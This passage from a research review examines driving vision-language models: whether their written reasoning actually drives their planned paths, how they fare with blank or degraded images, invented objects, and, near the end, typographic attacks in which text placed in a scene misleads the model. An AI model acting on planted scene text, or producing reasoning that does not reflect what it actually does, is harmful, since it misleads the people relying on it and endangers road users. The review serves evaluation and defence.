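| Images, motion and route data, written reasoning | 92.4 | 2.15% |
| Images, motion and route data, no reasoning | 92.6 | 2.55% |
| Motion and route data only | 92.5 | 2.45% |
| Images and written reasoning, no past positions | 87.9 | 5.09% |
| Images and written reasoning, no motion or route data | 79.2 | 6.58% |

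Removing the reasoning made no clear difference to the driving, and neither did removing the images, but removing the motion and route data made it much worse. Song and colleagues infer that the models extrapolate from the car's recent movement and don't use the reasoning they produce alongside. They call this the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis.

They also tested the finished model by replacing the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. Its score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. In a second test, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's past movement, so a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every output they inspected, the model wrote correct reasoning for the scene in the images and then planned a path in the opposite direction. While the model produced the path, its final layer gave 19 per cent of its attention weight to the reasoning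 and under 2 per cent to the images. Attention weight is evidently a poor guide to influence, since swapping the decision in the reasoning barely changed the score.

These results are strong evidence that the models had learned a shortcut, but weaker evidence that reasoning is useless. A model without images can't respond to a child in the road. If it scores as well as a model with images, the test must contain few moments when the images mattered, and those are the moments when reasoning about a hazard could help. It would be more informative to remove the motion and route data and then compare models with and without reasoning, but in Song and colleagues' main results, all the models without those data had some training in reasoning.

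### Switching the text off in one model

In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested SimLingo, a driving VLA that can either write about the scene before planning a path or plan the path directly. They ran the same model both ways, several times, on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. Using one model avoided the doubt about what else differed that comes with training two models separately.

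Written reasoning improved driving on 14.5 per cent of routes, worsened it on 23.6 per cent, and had no clear effect on the remaining 62 per cent. This is better evidence that text can change driving than Song and colleagues' results, because the model's weights were identical and the routes included emergencies. It gives little support to the idea that more reasoning makes driving safer.

Ling and colleagues then trained a very small network, which they call a gate, to switch on written reasoning only when it was likely to help. The gate uses the driving model's internal values to switch the reasoning on or off at each frame. With the gate, SimLingo successfully completed 76.2 per cent of routes, up from 67.3 per cent. On routes that tested emergency braking, its success rate rose from 81.7 to 93.3 per cent.

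The gate kept written reasoning off in most frames, so much of this gain may come from avoiding harmful text. Comparing this result with SimLingo run without written reasoning would show how much the remaining text contributed. How well the gate worked also depended on the model it was trained on. When Ling and colleagues used a gate trained on another driving VLA, SimLingo's success rate reached only 71.6 per cent. The car's motion and the complexity of the scene were poor predictors of when text would help, so a developer can't simply turn reasoning on for scenes that look difficult to a person.

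### Reasoning without words

A model can also work through possible futures without putting them into sentences. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tan, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, LCDrive. It proposes one second of movement, then predicts where nearby road users would be during that second, representing the prediction as a set of internal vectors. It repeats this until it has covered five seconds, then works through another possible future in the same way before producing its final path.

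The test used 23,758 clips of real driving. Reinforcement learning, in the last row, trains the model by trial and reward, giving higher rewards for paths closer to the human driver's.

| Form of reasoning | Average path error | Collisions within 5 seconds | Off the road within 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.762 m | 2.21% | 5.28% |
| Written | 1.650 m | 0.91% | 3.01% |
| Internal, before reinforcement learning | 1.668 m | 1.59% | 3.54% |
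| Internal, after reinforcement learning | 1.626 m | 0.84% | 3.29% |

The version that reasoned internally had lower path error and fewer collisions than the version that reasoned in writing, but only after reinforcement learning, which the written version did not receive. The written version, from the Alpamayo-R1 team, had trained on more than a hundred times as much driving data. Because of these differences, the table can't show which form of reasoning is better or that writing caused the improvement over no reasoning.

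The fairest comparison is between the versions with no reasoning and with internal reasoning, compared before reinforcement learning, because both started from the same model and driving clips. The internal-reasoning version had over a quarter fewer collisions, but it also had the advantage of training that included the labelled future positions of other road users.

The written version had a lower path error than LCDrive in nine of the 15 scenario types, although Tan and colleagues state that LCDrive did better in all of them. The nine include vehicles cutting in (1.88 against 2.39 metres) and encounters with pedestrians and cyclists (1.66 against 1.71 metres). Averaged over the 14 specific types, the two were level at 1.78 metres, so the result for hazards is closer to a draw than a win for LCDrive. LCDrive's overall lead came from the remaining category, general driving, which made up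 30 per cent of the clips.

Tang and colleagues list a similar model, OneVL, for which the gain was also small. The version that reasoned internally scored 88.84 on a planning benchmark and took 4.46 seconds, while a version that wrote out its reasoning scored 88.29 and took 6.58 seconds. So far, leaving out the written reasoning has improved speed more clearly than planning scores.

### Giving language to a planner

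Greer and colleagues, whose CLIP hazard alarm was described earlier, also tried adding language-related information to a planner. Their starting network plans a path from camera images, past motion and an intended manoeuvre. They added CLIP's vector for the whole scene and a similar vector from DINOv2, which was trained only on images.

The planner got worse, with its average path error rising from 1.42 to 2.01 metres over three seconds and from 3.35 to 4.34 metres over five. Human experts' ratings, which the benchmark uses to score paths, fell from 7.34 to 6.79 overall and from 7.38 to 6.95 in scenes with debris. Greer and colleagues suggest that a description of the whole scene loses the positions a planner needs. The result shows that features good enough for a rough hazard alarm can make planning worse when a developer feeds them directly into the planner. Because the CLIP and DINOv2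 features were added together, it is unclear which of them caused the decline.

In their other experiment, Greer and colleagues added a passenger's instruction to the prompt of OpenEMMA, a planner built on a general-purpose VLM. For example, the passenger might ask it to stop at the kerb before the crosswalk. They prompted the model to follow the passenger unless doing so would be unsafe.

| Scenes | No instruction | Best instruction | Average instruction | Worst instruction |
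|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,201 m | 10.0 m | 78.5 m | 151.4 m |
| Without about 20 extreme failures | 2.88 m | 2.73 m | 2.93 m | 3.11 m |

The average error was six kilometres because the planner occasionally produced wildly wrong coordinates, and instructions prevented most of those failures. In the other scenes, the average instruction made the path slightly worse. The best instruction for each scene reduced the error by 5 per cent, but the car's occupants would not know in advance which wording was best.

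The instructions also contained part of the answer, because annotators had watched each recording and written what a passenger might have said to produce the movement they saw. A planner that receives "stop at the kerb" has less need to recognise the pedestrian who makes stopping necessary. The experiment therefore shows that text can steer a planner, but a person supplied the useful knowledge. A different test is needed to find out whether a model's own text has a similar influence.

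### Changing what the model wrote

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026), a study from KAIST, a South Korean university. The researchers let one such model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model produce a path from the edited version. They kept the images, the car's past motion and the random seed the same.

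Any edit might disturb the path a little, even one that keeps the meaning. Manalu and colleagues therefore also had a language model paraphrase the original reasoning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of an edit = *D*(path after edit, original path) − *D*(path after paraphrase, original path)

where *D* is the average distance between two paths. An effect of zero means that changing the meaning moved the path no more than rewording it did. To give the distances a scale, they also blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved then. For Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of Alpamayo-R1, blanking the cameras moved the path by 3.28 metres on average. Giving it a wrong decision moved the path by 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, or 19 per cent of the camera effect.

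The team tested four models on 799 scenes from DriveLM, a public driving dataset, and 349 from a dataset published by NVIDIA. The percentages below are calculated from their distances.

| Edit | AutoVLA (DriveLM) | ORION (DriveLM) | AutoVLA (NVIDIA) | Alpamayo-R1 (NVIDIA) | Alpamayo-1.5 (NVIDIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 19% | 7% | 26% | 7% | 0% |
| Replace it with dots | 17% | 8% | 17% | 1% | 3% |
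| Insert a decision from another scene | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% | 14% |
| Negate the decision | 1% | 4% | 1% | 3% | 18% |
| Rewrite the decision so that it is wrong | 8% | −1% | 10% | 15% | 19% |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the three edits that changed the meaning of the reasoning had an average effect of about 3 per cent of the camera effect, compared with about 16 per cent for removing the text or replacing it with dots. These models evidently depend on having text where the reasoning normally goes, but much less on its content. A developer who only compared them with and without text might wrongly conclude that they were acting on their reasoning.

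Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. All three changes to the text's meaning moved its path, by 14 to 19 per cent of the camera effect, but deleting the text moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did. This is possibly because the images already determine most of the path, so correct text adds little, while wrong text can still shift it.

Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly only to the rewritten decision. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released version they tested had only supervised training, while Alpamayo-1.5 also had reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is therefore a plausible cause of Alpamayo-1.5's greater sensitivity. The paper *Alpamayo-R1* describes a form of this training that rewards a model when the manoeuvre it describes matches the path it produces, and reports a 37 per cent improvement in that match.

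Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and path weak. That seems right for AutoVLA and ORION, but for Alpamayo-1.5 it depends on what the effect is measured against. Blanking every camera is an extreme change, and a model may respond with a path unlike anything it would normally drive. The rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did. That is more than the width of a car and could determine whether the car clears a parked truck.

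If editing the reasoning has only a small effect on the car's path, that doesn't necessarily mean the model is at fault. When the cameras show a truck on the left and the reasoning is edited to say "go left", a safe model should still not steer left. The experiment measures whether the path depends on the reasoning, but not whether that dependence makes driving safer.

### Whether the path matches the text

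Manalu and colleagues also checked the unedited outputs. In scenes where a model had written that it would move left or right, they compared that direction with the side on which its path ended.

| Model and scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA (NVIDIA) | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1 (NVIDIA) | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 (NVIDIA) | 71 of 155 | 46% |

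AutoVLA's path almost always matched its written reasoning, but changing that reasoning hardly affected the path. This may be because the model receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, along with the images. The text and the path could both follow it without either influencing the other. Agreement between reasoning and action therefore does not show that the reasoning caused the action.

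The direction stated in the Alpamayo models' reasoning matched the side on which the path ended no more often than chance. The measure may be partly responsible. Their reasoning often describes a nudge around an obstacle, and once the car returns to its lane, a bend in the road could determine the side on which the path ends. By contrast, AutoVLA's left and right paths ended a median of about seven metres apart, so many of them were probably full turns. Measuring the largest sideways movement during the manoeuvre would be fairer to Alpamayo, though a passenger told that the car would move right still could not have relied on it.

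### Removing an object from the images

Manalu and colleagues ran another experiment that comes closer to hazard detection. They found scenes in which one object appeared in a model's reasoning as the cause of its decision, then erased that object from every camera frame, along with its shadow and reflections. They discarded edits that left visible traces. This left 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each model then generated new reasoning and a new path.

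After an object was erased from the images, the new reasoning consistently stopped mentioning it, so the text did depend on the images. However, the path did not always change with the text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's original reasoning described nudging right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the reasoning described nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues compared texts and paths by inspection and do not report how often such mismatches occurred.

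This is encouraging for using the text as a hazard report, but it covers only objects the models had already detected, not hazards they missed. A more direct test of detection would be to add an object to an empty road and check whether both the text and the path change.

### Questions about causes

Other researchers have asked the models directly about causes. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the objects in a scene by their effect on the car. A green light that lets the car proceed is active. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant, since one step into the road would change what the car should do. A parked vehicle that could not plausibly affect how the car drives is a distractor. Dormant objects are close to what this report calls semantic hazards.

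The benchmark has 7,285 questions about 850 real scenes. Most of the questions can be answered with yes or no, and some ask what would happen if an object were removed or a light turned red. A language model drafted the causal labels, and people reviewed all of them, making corrections in 46 per cent of the scenes.

Guessing would score 45.8 per cent. The best of 13 models, NVIDIA's general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, scored 70.6 per cent, and four driving VLAs scored below chance. Chembu and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong, so trouble with the answer format may partly explain the scores below chance. The average score on dormant objects was 48.5 per cent, the lowest of the three kinds.

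Training a model to drive seems to have weakened this ability. Chembu and colleagues compared four driving VLAs with general-purpose models built on the same language model. The driving models scored 2 to 34 points lower, and Alpamayo-1.5 had the largest drop. On average, the driving models did 7 points better on active objects than on distractors, while the general-purpose models did better on distractors by a similar margin. In a hazard alarm, the driving models would tend to give more false alarms and the general-purpose models more misses.

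Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had little correlation with error in the path (−0.1). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate link can't be ruled out. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error, at 0.68 metres, but ranked seventh on the questions.

Chembu and colleagues also asked the models for a path under a changed condition, such as a light that had turned red, and compared it with a reference path they built for that condition. Some models kept their original path, some swerved wildly and some stopped. Most driving VLAs have had little training on hypothetical scenes, so this is a harsh test of how they would respond to a real red light.

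A correlation across models can't show whether any one model uses its own reasoning. To test this, Chembu and colleagues swapped in contradictory reasoning, as the KAIST team did. Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change, but they tested only one scene. Manalu and colleagues found an effect of 14 to 19 per cent over 349 driving events, which is much better evidence about that model.

### Speed information that models fail to report

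A wrong answer can mean that a model lacks the information, or that it has the information but fails to put it into words. Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026), in *Speed in the Blind Spot*, distinguished between these possibilities for speed. They asked VLMs how fast the camera car and a marked vehicle were moving, and how fast the camera car should be moving three seconds later. They also fitted probes, simple linear formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal values.

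The probes' estimates of the camera car's own speed were off by an average of 4.7 to 5.8 kilometres per hour, while the same three models' stated answers were off by 10.2 to 16.8. A guess of the same middling speed for every scene would have been off by 10.5. Two of the models barely beat that and the third did much worse, although all three contained much more accurate information about the speed.

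Judging the speed of other vehicles was harder. Models had to say whether a marked vehicle was stopped, slow or moving at a moderate speed, and were scored by F1 averaged over the three classes. Chance is 33 per cent, and without extra training no model's stated answers exceeded 43 per cent. The probes mostly did little better, so the information was largely missing from the models' internal representations. This matters more for hazard detection, because the danger from a car pulling out depends on its speed.

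Alpamayo-1.5 was an exception. A probe scored 61 per cent on the other vehicle's speed, while the model's stated answers scored 30 per cent. Driving training may have taught it about other vehicles without teaching it to report what it had learned. It also did not reliably follow Winter and colleagues' usual answer format, so they had to give it multiple-choice questions. This trouble with the format may help to explain its low score on CausalDriveBench.

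The probes had an advantage because Winter and colleagues fitted them on 6,000 labelled examples, while the models were given none. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL to report the car's own speed, its score rose from 41 to 90 per cent, above the 77 per cent the probe had reached before fine-tuning. Much of the gap therefore came from a lack of training on this kind of question.

The models were also misled when the prompt contained a false speed for the camera car. The median score fell to 11 per cent, well below chance, because the models relied on the number in the text instead of the video, much as Song and colleagues' models had relied on false motion data.

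### Whether reasoning helps during training

Defenders of written reasoning can accept most of these results and still argue that it is useful. Learning to explain a decision may force a model to represent the pedestrian or the red light, and the model can then use that representation to plan its path, whether or not it writes anything. Tang and colleagues suggest that text may be most useful as a training aid, which developers can shorten or remove before the model drives.

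The clearest evidence that written reasoning can help largely through training comes from *TacitVLA* (2026), which presents a design for vision-language-action (VLA) models in general. The part of the network that produces actions has no access to the reasoning text the model is currently writing. The model still performed as well as a version that waited for its text, and responded up to 3.4 times faster. Its success rate was also up to 17 percentage points higher than that of the same architecture trained without reasoning.

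The evidence for driving models is less direct. This explanation is compatible with Alpamayo-R1's gains, with the finding that deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text barely changed its path, and with the performance of the student model in *Orion-Lite*, which had no language model but outperformed its teacher. Song and colleagues' result counts against it. They trained matched models with and without reasoning and found no difference, though a model could pass the test they used without images.

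Researchers could delete the written reasoning from a model trained on it, then measure how far the model's path is from the human driver's. If the error stayed below that of a path-only version, that would suggest the improvement came from training on the reasoning, not from having the text present. Manalu and colleagues measured how far the path moved after deletion, but not whether it became better or worse.

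### Recognising a hazard and planning around it

A weak link between text and path matters most in a driving VLA, where the path controls the car. If the model's text includes a warning that a child may run out but its path stays the same, it has detected the hazard without responding to it. The car can also slow for a hazard that is missing from the text. A recall figure based on the text alone could therefore overstate or understate how many hazards the car would respond to. Testers need to score the text and the path separately on the same scenes.

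When a language model runs as a separate monitor, as Runwal and colleagues proposed, other software acts on its answer. The answer then affects the car even if it would not have influenced a driving path planned by the same network. The important questions for a monitor are whether its answers are right and whether writing out the reasoning first makes them more accurate.

Hardly any of the experiments in this section measured whether written reasoning improves hazard detection. Bhat and colleagues' test on crash footage came closest. Their model did worse when it reasoned first, but its training had favoured direct answers. A fair test would train one model equally on direct and reasoned answers, run it both ways on the same labelled hazards, and compare recall at the same false-alarm rate.

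The speed results suggest another option for monitors, which is to attach a small classifier to the model's internal values, as VLAlert already does. If those values contain better information than the model's written answer, the classifier may give a better alarm. It would still need labelled hazards for training, and it could not supply information the network lacks, such as the speed of the car about to pull out.

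## Stress tests: poor images, changed wording and misleading text

Manalu and colleagues blanked a car's cameras to see how far its planned path would move. The same method can test a hazard monitor. If its answers stay the same without a picture, it isn't detecting hazards, however sensible the answers sound.

### Answering without a picture

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, ran this test on 12 VLMs. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 1,261 questions about 200 moments from real drives, covering how nearby road users are moving, what they will do next, and what the car should do. Each model answered the questions using clean images, images artificially damaged in 15 ways (such as fog, darkness, blur and lost frames), and entirely black images.

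The table shows accuracy on 200 multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33 per cent. People scored 93 per cent with clean images.

| Model | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
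| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

The first four models scored almost the same when the image was replaced with a black one. The other three lost 20 to 37 points, so their answers had depended on the image. Two of those three fell well below chance, possibly because they did not choose an answer. That would be the right response to a black image, but it counts as an error.

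The models can guess because the questions contain clues. Each question includes the camera's name and the object's position in the image, and a vehicle in the middle of the front view is probably driving the same way as the car. In the original data, the answer to 78.6 per cent of the questions about the car's own movement was "going straight", so a model could do well by always giving that answer. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers, but the clues about position remained.

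Guessing also helps to explain why the models seemed robust to damaged images. GPT-4o scored 35.4 out of 100 on perception questions with clean images and 35.3 on average with damaged ones, while people's scores fell from 47.7 to 38.3. A model that hardly uses the image will score about the same when the image gets worse. A steady score in fog is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the score drops when the image is missing.

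Many driving benchmarks would miss this problem because they grade written answers by how closely the words match a reference answer. ROUGE-L, for example, uses the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If the reference is "Slow down because a pedestrian is crossing the road", the answer "Slow down because a pedestrian is leaving the road" shares eight of its nine words and scores 0.89, although it gets the danger wrong. "Brake, someone is walking in front of us" gets the danger right but shares only one word and scores 0.12.

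The DriveLM model, which had been trained on answers in the benchmark's format, had by far the highest ROUGE-L scores, but it fell behind GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2-VL when another language model graded the content of the answers. Xie and colleagues conclude that training had mainly taught DriveLM the answer template.

Grading by a language model has problems too. In one example, the grade for the same answer fell from 86 to 60 when the grader also received the question and a description of the object. In another, an answer earned 60 out of 100 points, including 25 for clarity and grammar.

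### Recognising that evidence is missing

The DriveBench models are now old, but newer ones behave similarly. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) compared six open models' answers with and without images and again found confident driving decisions when no images were provided.

Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, used a subtler test that removed only the evidence a question needed. For a question about whether a car is moving, they might remove the earlier frames. The car is still visible, but a single frame does not show its motion, so the model should decline to answer. The test has 2,830 questions, each in a version with enough evidence and a version without.

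| Model | Correct with enough evidence | Answered anyway without it | Right on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3% | 30.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 50.7% | 17.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4% | 55.9% | 13.7% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.6% | 59.0% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5% | 70.6% | 8.6% |

The problem was clearest in questions about motion. Qwen3-VL answered 83 per cent of them correctly when given enough evidence, but handled both versions of a question correctly only 1 per cent of the time. This matters for hazard detection because a parked car and a car pulling out can look the same in one frame.

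Nguyen and colleagues largely fixed the fault in two of the models by training them on examples of when to decline. After training, Gemma answered without enough evidence in only 0.4 per cent of cases and Qwen3-VL in 1.7 per cent. Both also became more accurate when the evidence was sufficient. However, the researchers removed evidence in the same way for training and testing, so it is unclear whether the models would also decline in fog or glare.

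Some models can recognise a poor image but don't mention it unless prompted. When Xie and colleagues named the image damage in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 8 points and LLaVA-NeXT's by nearly 20, partly because models began to reply that they could not tell. A lower score may therefore reflect safer behaviour, since a car can slow down when its monitor reports that the image is too poor to judge.

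Other changes in wording bring no such benefit. Earlier tests showed how much the CLIP alarm and Runwal and colleagues' monitor depended on their prompts. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* reports that models also have persistent biases towards agreeing or disagreeing. A monitor that tends to agree would report a hazard when asked "Is there a hazard?" and a clear road when asked "Is the road clear?" Developers can easily test for this by asking both questions about the same scenes.

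### Glare, fog, rain and darkness

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Alpamayo-1.5, on images with artificial glare, fog, motion blur or a partly blocked lens. On questions from French driving-theory tests, none of these lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. On questions about the number, type and position of objects, glare reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy from 42.1 to 29.5 per cent and Gemma4's from 38.0 to 29.8, while fog lowered accuracy by at most 2.8 points. The contrast between the two sets of questions fits the explanation from DriveBench, since a model can answer many theory questions from general knowledge of driving but can't use that knowledge to count the cars in an image.

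Qwen3.5 also became less accurate under glare, but the reported gaps between its confidence and its accuracy suggest that its average confidence stayed just above 90 per cent. A car could not use that confidence to detect when the monitor had stopped working.

Mammen and colleagues then tried a method that strengthens the parts of an image the model already attends to most. Under glare, it raised Qwen3.5's accuracy on the object questions by 5.4 points but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's by 2.4, so it does not help every model.

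Poor weather affects planning as well as answers. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) gives results for a VLM-based planner under artificial weather. The table shows the results at the most severe level of each condition, averaged over one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Condition | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.69 m | 0.29% |
| Rain | 0.75 m | 0.48% |
| Fog | 0.82 m | 0.45% |
| Snow | 0.92 m | 0.49% |
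| Darkness | 0.94 m | 0.54% |

Darkness did the most harm. Every condition raised the collision rate by at least half, although all the rates stayed below 1 per cent. Path error was slightly higher in the lightest artificial rain (0.79 metres) than in the heaviest, so these severity levels are only a rough guide to difficulty.

A planner without a language model might have done no better. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared ten versions of driving VLAs with DriveWAM, a planner that ran without a VLM. Blur and dimming lowered DriveWAM's score on a 100-point driving scale by 1.8 points on average. Six of the VLAs lost more, including AutoVLA, which lost 7.2, and four lost less. The choice of model mattered more than whether it included a language model. Results on clean images were also a poor guide to choosing a model, because artificial snow reversed the ranking of 17 of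 the 55 possible pairs.

Fu and colleagues reduced the performance drop by including blurred and darkened images in training, the standard remedy for ordinary image classifiers. For one planner, the average drop from blur and dimming shrank from 2.20 points to 0.38, and performance on clean images did not suffer. The training also helped with motion blur but hardly at all with image compression or noise, so a developer would probably have to train for each broad kind of image damage.

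Artificial filters may also differ from real weather in important ways. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore used recordings from real fog, rain, snow and darkness, with more than 13,000 test questions about camera, lidar and radar data. Many models chose cautious actions but could not reliably identify where the danger was or which path was safe. A model that habitually chooses caution scores well on questions about what to do in fog, but it would produce false alarms in a car. The test may have underrated the models somewhat, because it presented the lidar and radar data as pictures from above, a format that was probably rare in their training data.

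Real bad weather does not always favour detectors, as Gemini 3's lead in Zhou and colleagues' comparison showed.

### Invented objects

A VLM can describe an object that isn't there, which researchers call a hallucination. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) distinguishes invented objects from missed and miscounted ones, but combines these errors in one ratio for each image. Developers need separate figures because an invented object can make a car brake unnecessarily, while a missed one can lead to a collision.

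*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, counted invented objects in the written reasoning of driving VLAs. In simulated scenes with a pedestrian, ORION's text included an invented object in 60 to 72 per cent of cases, compared with 3 to 21 per cent for the two Alpamayo models. ORION had been trained in this simulator, unlike the Alpamayo models, so unfamiliar images can't explain its higher rate.

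Invented objects can also stop a car. On an empty suburban route, Alpamayo-1.5 got stuck in all four attempts while its text described speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the researchers replaced the text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time, which suggests that the invented obstacles had stopped it. Alpamayo-1.5 learned from real video, so it may invent fewer obstacles on real roads.

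Poor images can lead models to name more objects that are not there. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, compared the objects that models named in street photographs with those actually present. With clean photographs, 12 per cent of the types of object that Qwen2-VL named were absent. The figure rose to 20 per cent with moderate motion blur and 15 per cent in severe darkness, but fell to between 7 and 9 per cent when a block covered part of the image.

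Models may also fill in details from the kinds of road common in their training data. Al Maruf and colleagues marked 57 per cent of their Bangladeshi scenes as likely to make a model assume features of Western roads, such as a zebra crossing that isn't there. They warned the models of this risk in the prompt and asked them to flag such scenes, but the models almost never did. The test measured awareness of the risk, not how often the models invented such details.

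### Missed, small and distant objects

The Uber study also recorded how often each model's text mentioned the one object that mattered in a scene, at different distances.

| Object and model | Over 20 m | 10–20 m | Under 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the car's lane, ORION | 39% | 25% | 100% |
| Pedestrian in the car's lane, Alpamayo-R1 | 71% | 75% | 83% |
| Pedestrian in the car's lane, Alpamayo-1.5 | 76% | 76% | 86% |
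| Red light, ORION | 37% | 100% | 86% |
| Red light, Alpamayo-R1 | 28% | 51% | 75% |
| Red light, Alpamayo-1.5 | 24% | 51% | 89% |

ORION's output always mentioned the pedestrian when they were within 10 metres, but a car travelling at 44 miles per hour needs far more distance than that to stop. An average over all distances would hide this problem. All three models had difficulty with distant traffic lights, which take up few pixels.

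A model may detect an object but leave it out of its text. As the car approached a stopped vehicle that wasn't in its way, the rate at which Alpamayo-1.5 mentioned that vehicle fell from 99 to 72 per cent. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues attribute this to the model filtering for relevance. That would not explain leaving out a pedestrian standing in the lane.

Cheng and Li counted an image as a failure if the model left out even one type of safety-critical object, such as pedestrians or traffic signs. Qwen2-VL failed on 72 per cent of clean images, 70 per cent of images in severe darkness and 86 per cent of images with severe motion blur. The rates are all multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests a sample of about 50 images, so even the rise with blur could be partly due to chance.

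Cheng and Li also tested three specialised networks that label every pixel of an image. In severe darkness, the overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 0.77 to 0.26 for the network that had done best on clean images. They argue that VLMs can fail badly in conditions where such networks lose only a little accuracy. Their darkness results don't support this for missed objects, because the specialised network lost most of its accuracy while Qwen2-VL's failure rate barely changed. The two measures are too different to show which kind of model performs better in the dark.

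### Different judgements of the same danger

Even when an image is clear, the choice of model can change how dangerous a scene is rated. In the March 2026 study mentioned earlier, Carvalho and colleagues selected 16 seven-second periods in which a pedestrian was close to the car. They gave the same records of the car's movement, nearby objects and road to GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Chat and a version of GPT-4o that accepts images, and gave GPT-4o camera images as well. Each model rated the danger from 0 to 6 and chose the main cause from a fixed list.

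GPT-4o gave higher ratings on average and rated more scenes 4 or above, which the researchers treated as high risk. All three models most often named pedestrians as the main cause. After pedestrians, DeepSeek most often named a rear-end collision, GPT-4o-mini a conflict from the side, and GPT-4o dense traffic, so a driver would look in a different direction depending on the warning.

The two text-only models cited more evidence for their ratings, which would make their warnings easier to check afterwards. But they may not have used more evidence, since GPT-4o may have used information from the images without listing it.

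Carvalho and colleagues combined the models' differences in severity, high-risk ratings, evidence and causes into one measure of disagreement. Disagreement was low in five scenes, medium in six and high in five. These levels compare the models with one another, not with a correct answer, so the most cautious model may have been right or prone to false alarms. The images could also explain some of GPT-4o's caution. Running each model several times on the same records would show how much of the disagreement is random.

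A developer who replaces one language model with another should repeat the safety tests, even if the inputs and prompt stay the same. A car might also run two models and slow down or look again when they disagree about a scene, though this would miss cases where both make the same mistake.

### Misleading text and patterns

A language layer has to read text, since a temporary "road closed" sign may be the only warning of a hazard. Reading text also exposes the layer to typographic attacks, in which someone places text in the scene to mislead it.

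Misleading text in an image can affect a VLM because the model processes the image and the developer's prompt in one sequence of tokens. Nothing in that design firmly separates text in the scene from instructions the model should follow. CLIP is vulnerable for a simpler reason. It learned to match images with captions, so a printed word can make an image match more strongly with captions containing that word, even when the object beside it is something else.

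*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text reduced accuracy by an average of 26 per cent. Handwritten text had much the same effect as text added digitally. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes earlier work in which text in a scene influenced a robot's actions. These findings show that text can mislead such systems, but not how often this would happen in a car whose camera captures a sign briefly and from a changing angle.

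There is less evidence on defences. *QuISE* (2026) used 600 images containing misleading text to compare the effects of changing the text's appearance with those of changing or removing its meaning. The meaning was the main cause of the errors, so image processing that only makes such text less prominent is likely to be a weak defence.

QuISE proposes editing text that is irrelevant to the question. This would be harder in a car, where almost any sign could be relevant to a question about hazards. A filter that removed every unexpected instruction might also remove a real warning about a flooded road.

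Defences also need testing on each model. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, found that vulnerability varied so much between models that no single defence would suit all of them.

Ordinary detectors have a related weakness. Researchers have known for about a decade that printed patterns can make image-recognition networks misidentify or miss an object. A VLM's vision encoder is also a neural network, so adding a VLM does not remove this risk. Detectors can also mistake a picture, such as the stop sign on a billboard, for a real object, though a language layer may correct this.

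### Which risks are new

| Problem | Ordinary detector | Language layer |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness, fog, blur or glare | Misses more objects | Also loses accuracy, and may fill gaps with plausible guesses |
| Small or distant objects | Often misses them | Often misses them, and may lose more detail when it compresses the image |
| Misleading patterns | Can misidentify or miss an object | Shares the risk through its vision encoder |
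| Missing image | Has no visual basis for a box | Can still give a plausible answer |
| Invented objects | Draws false boxes, limited to its trained classes | Can describe almost any object, with a convincing explanation |
| Changed question | Takes no question | May give a different answer |
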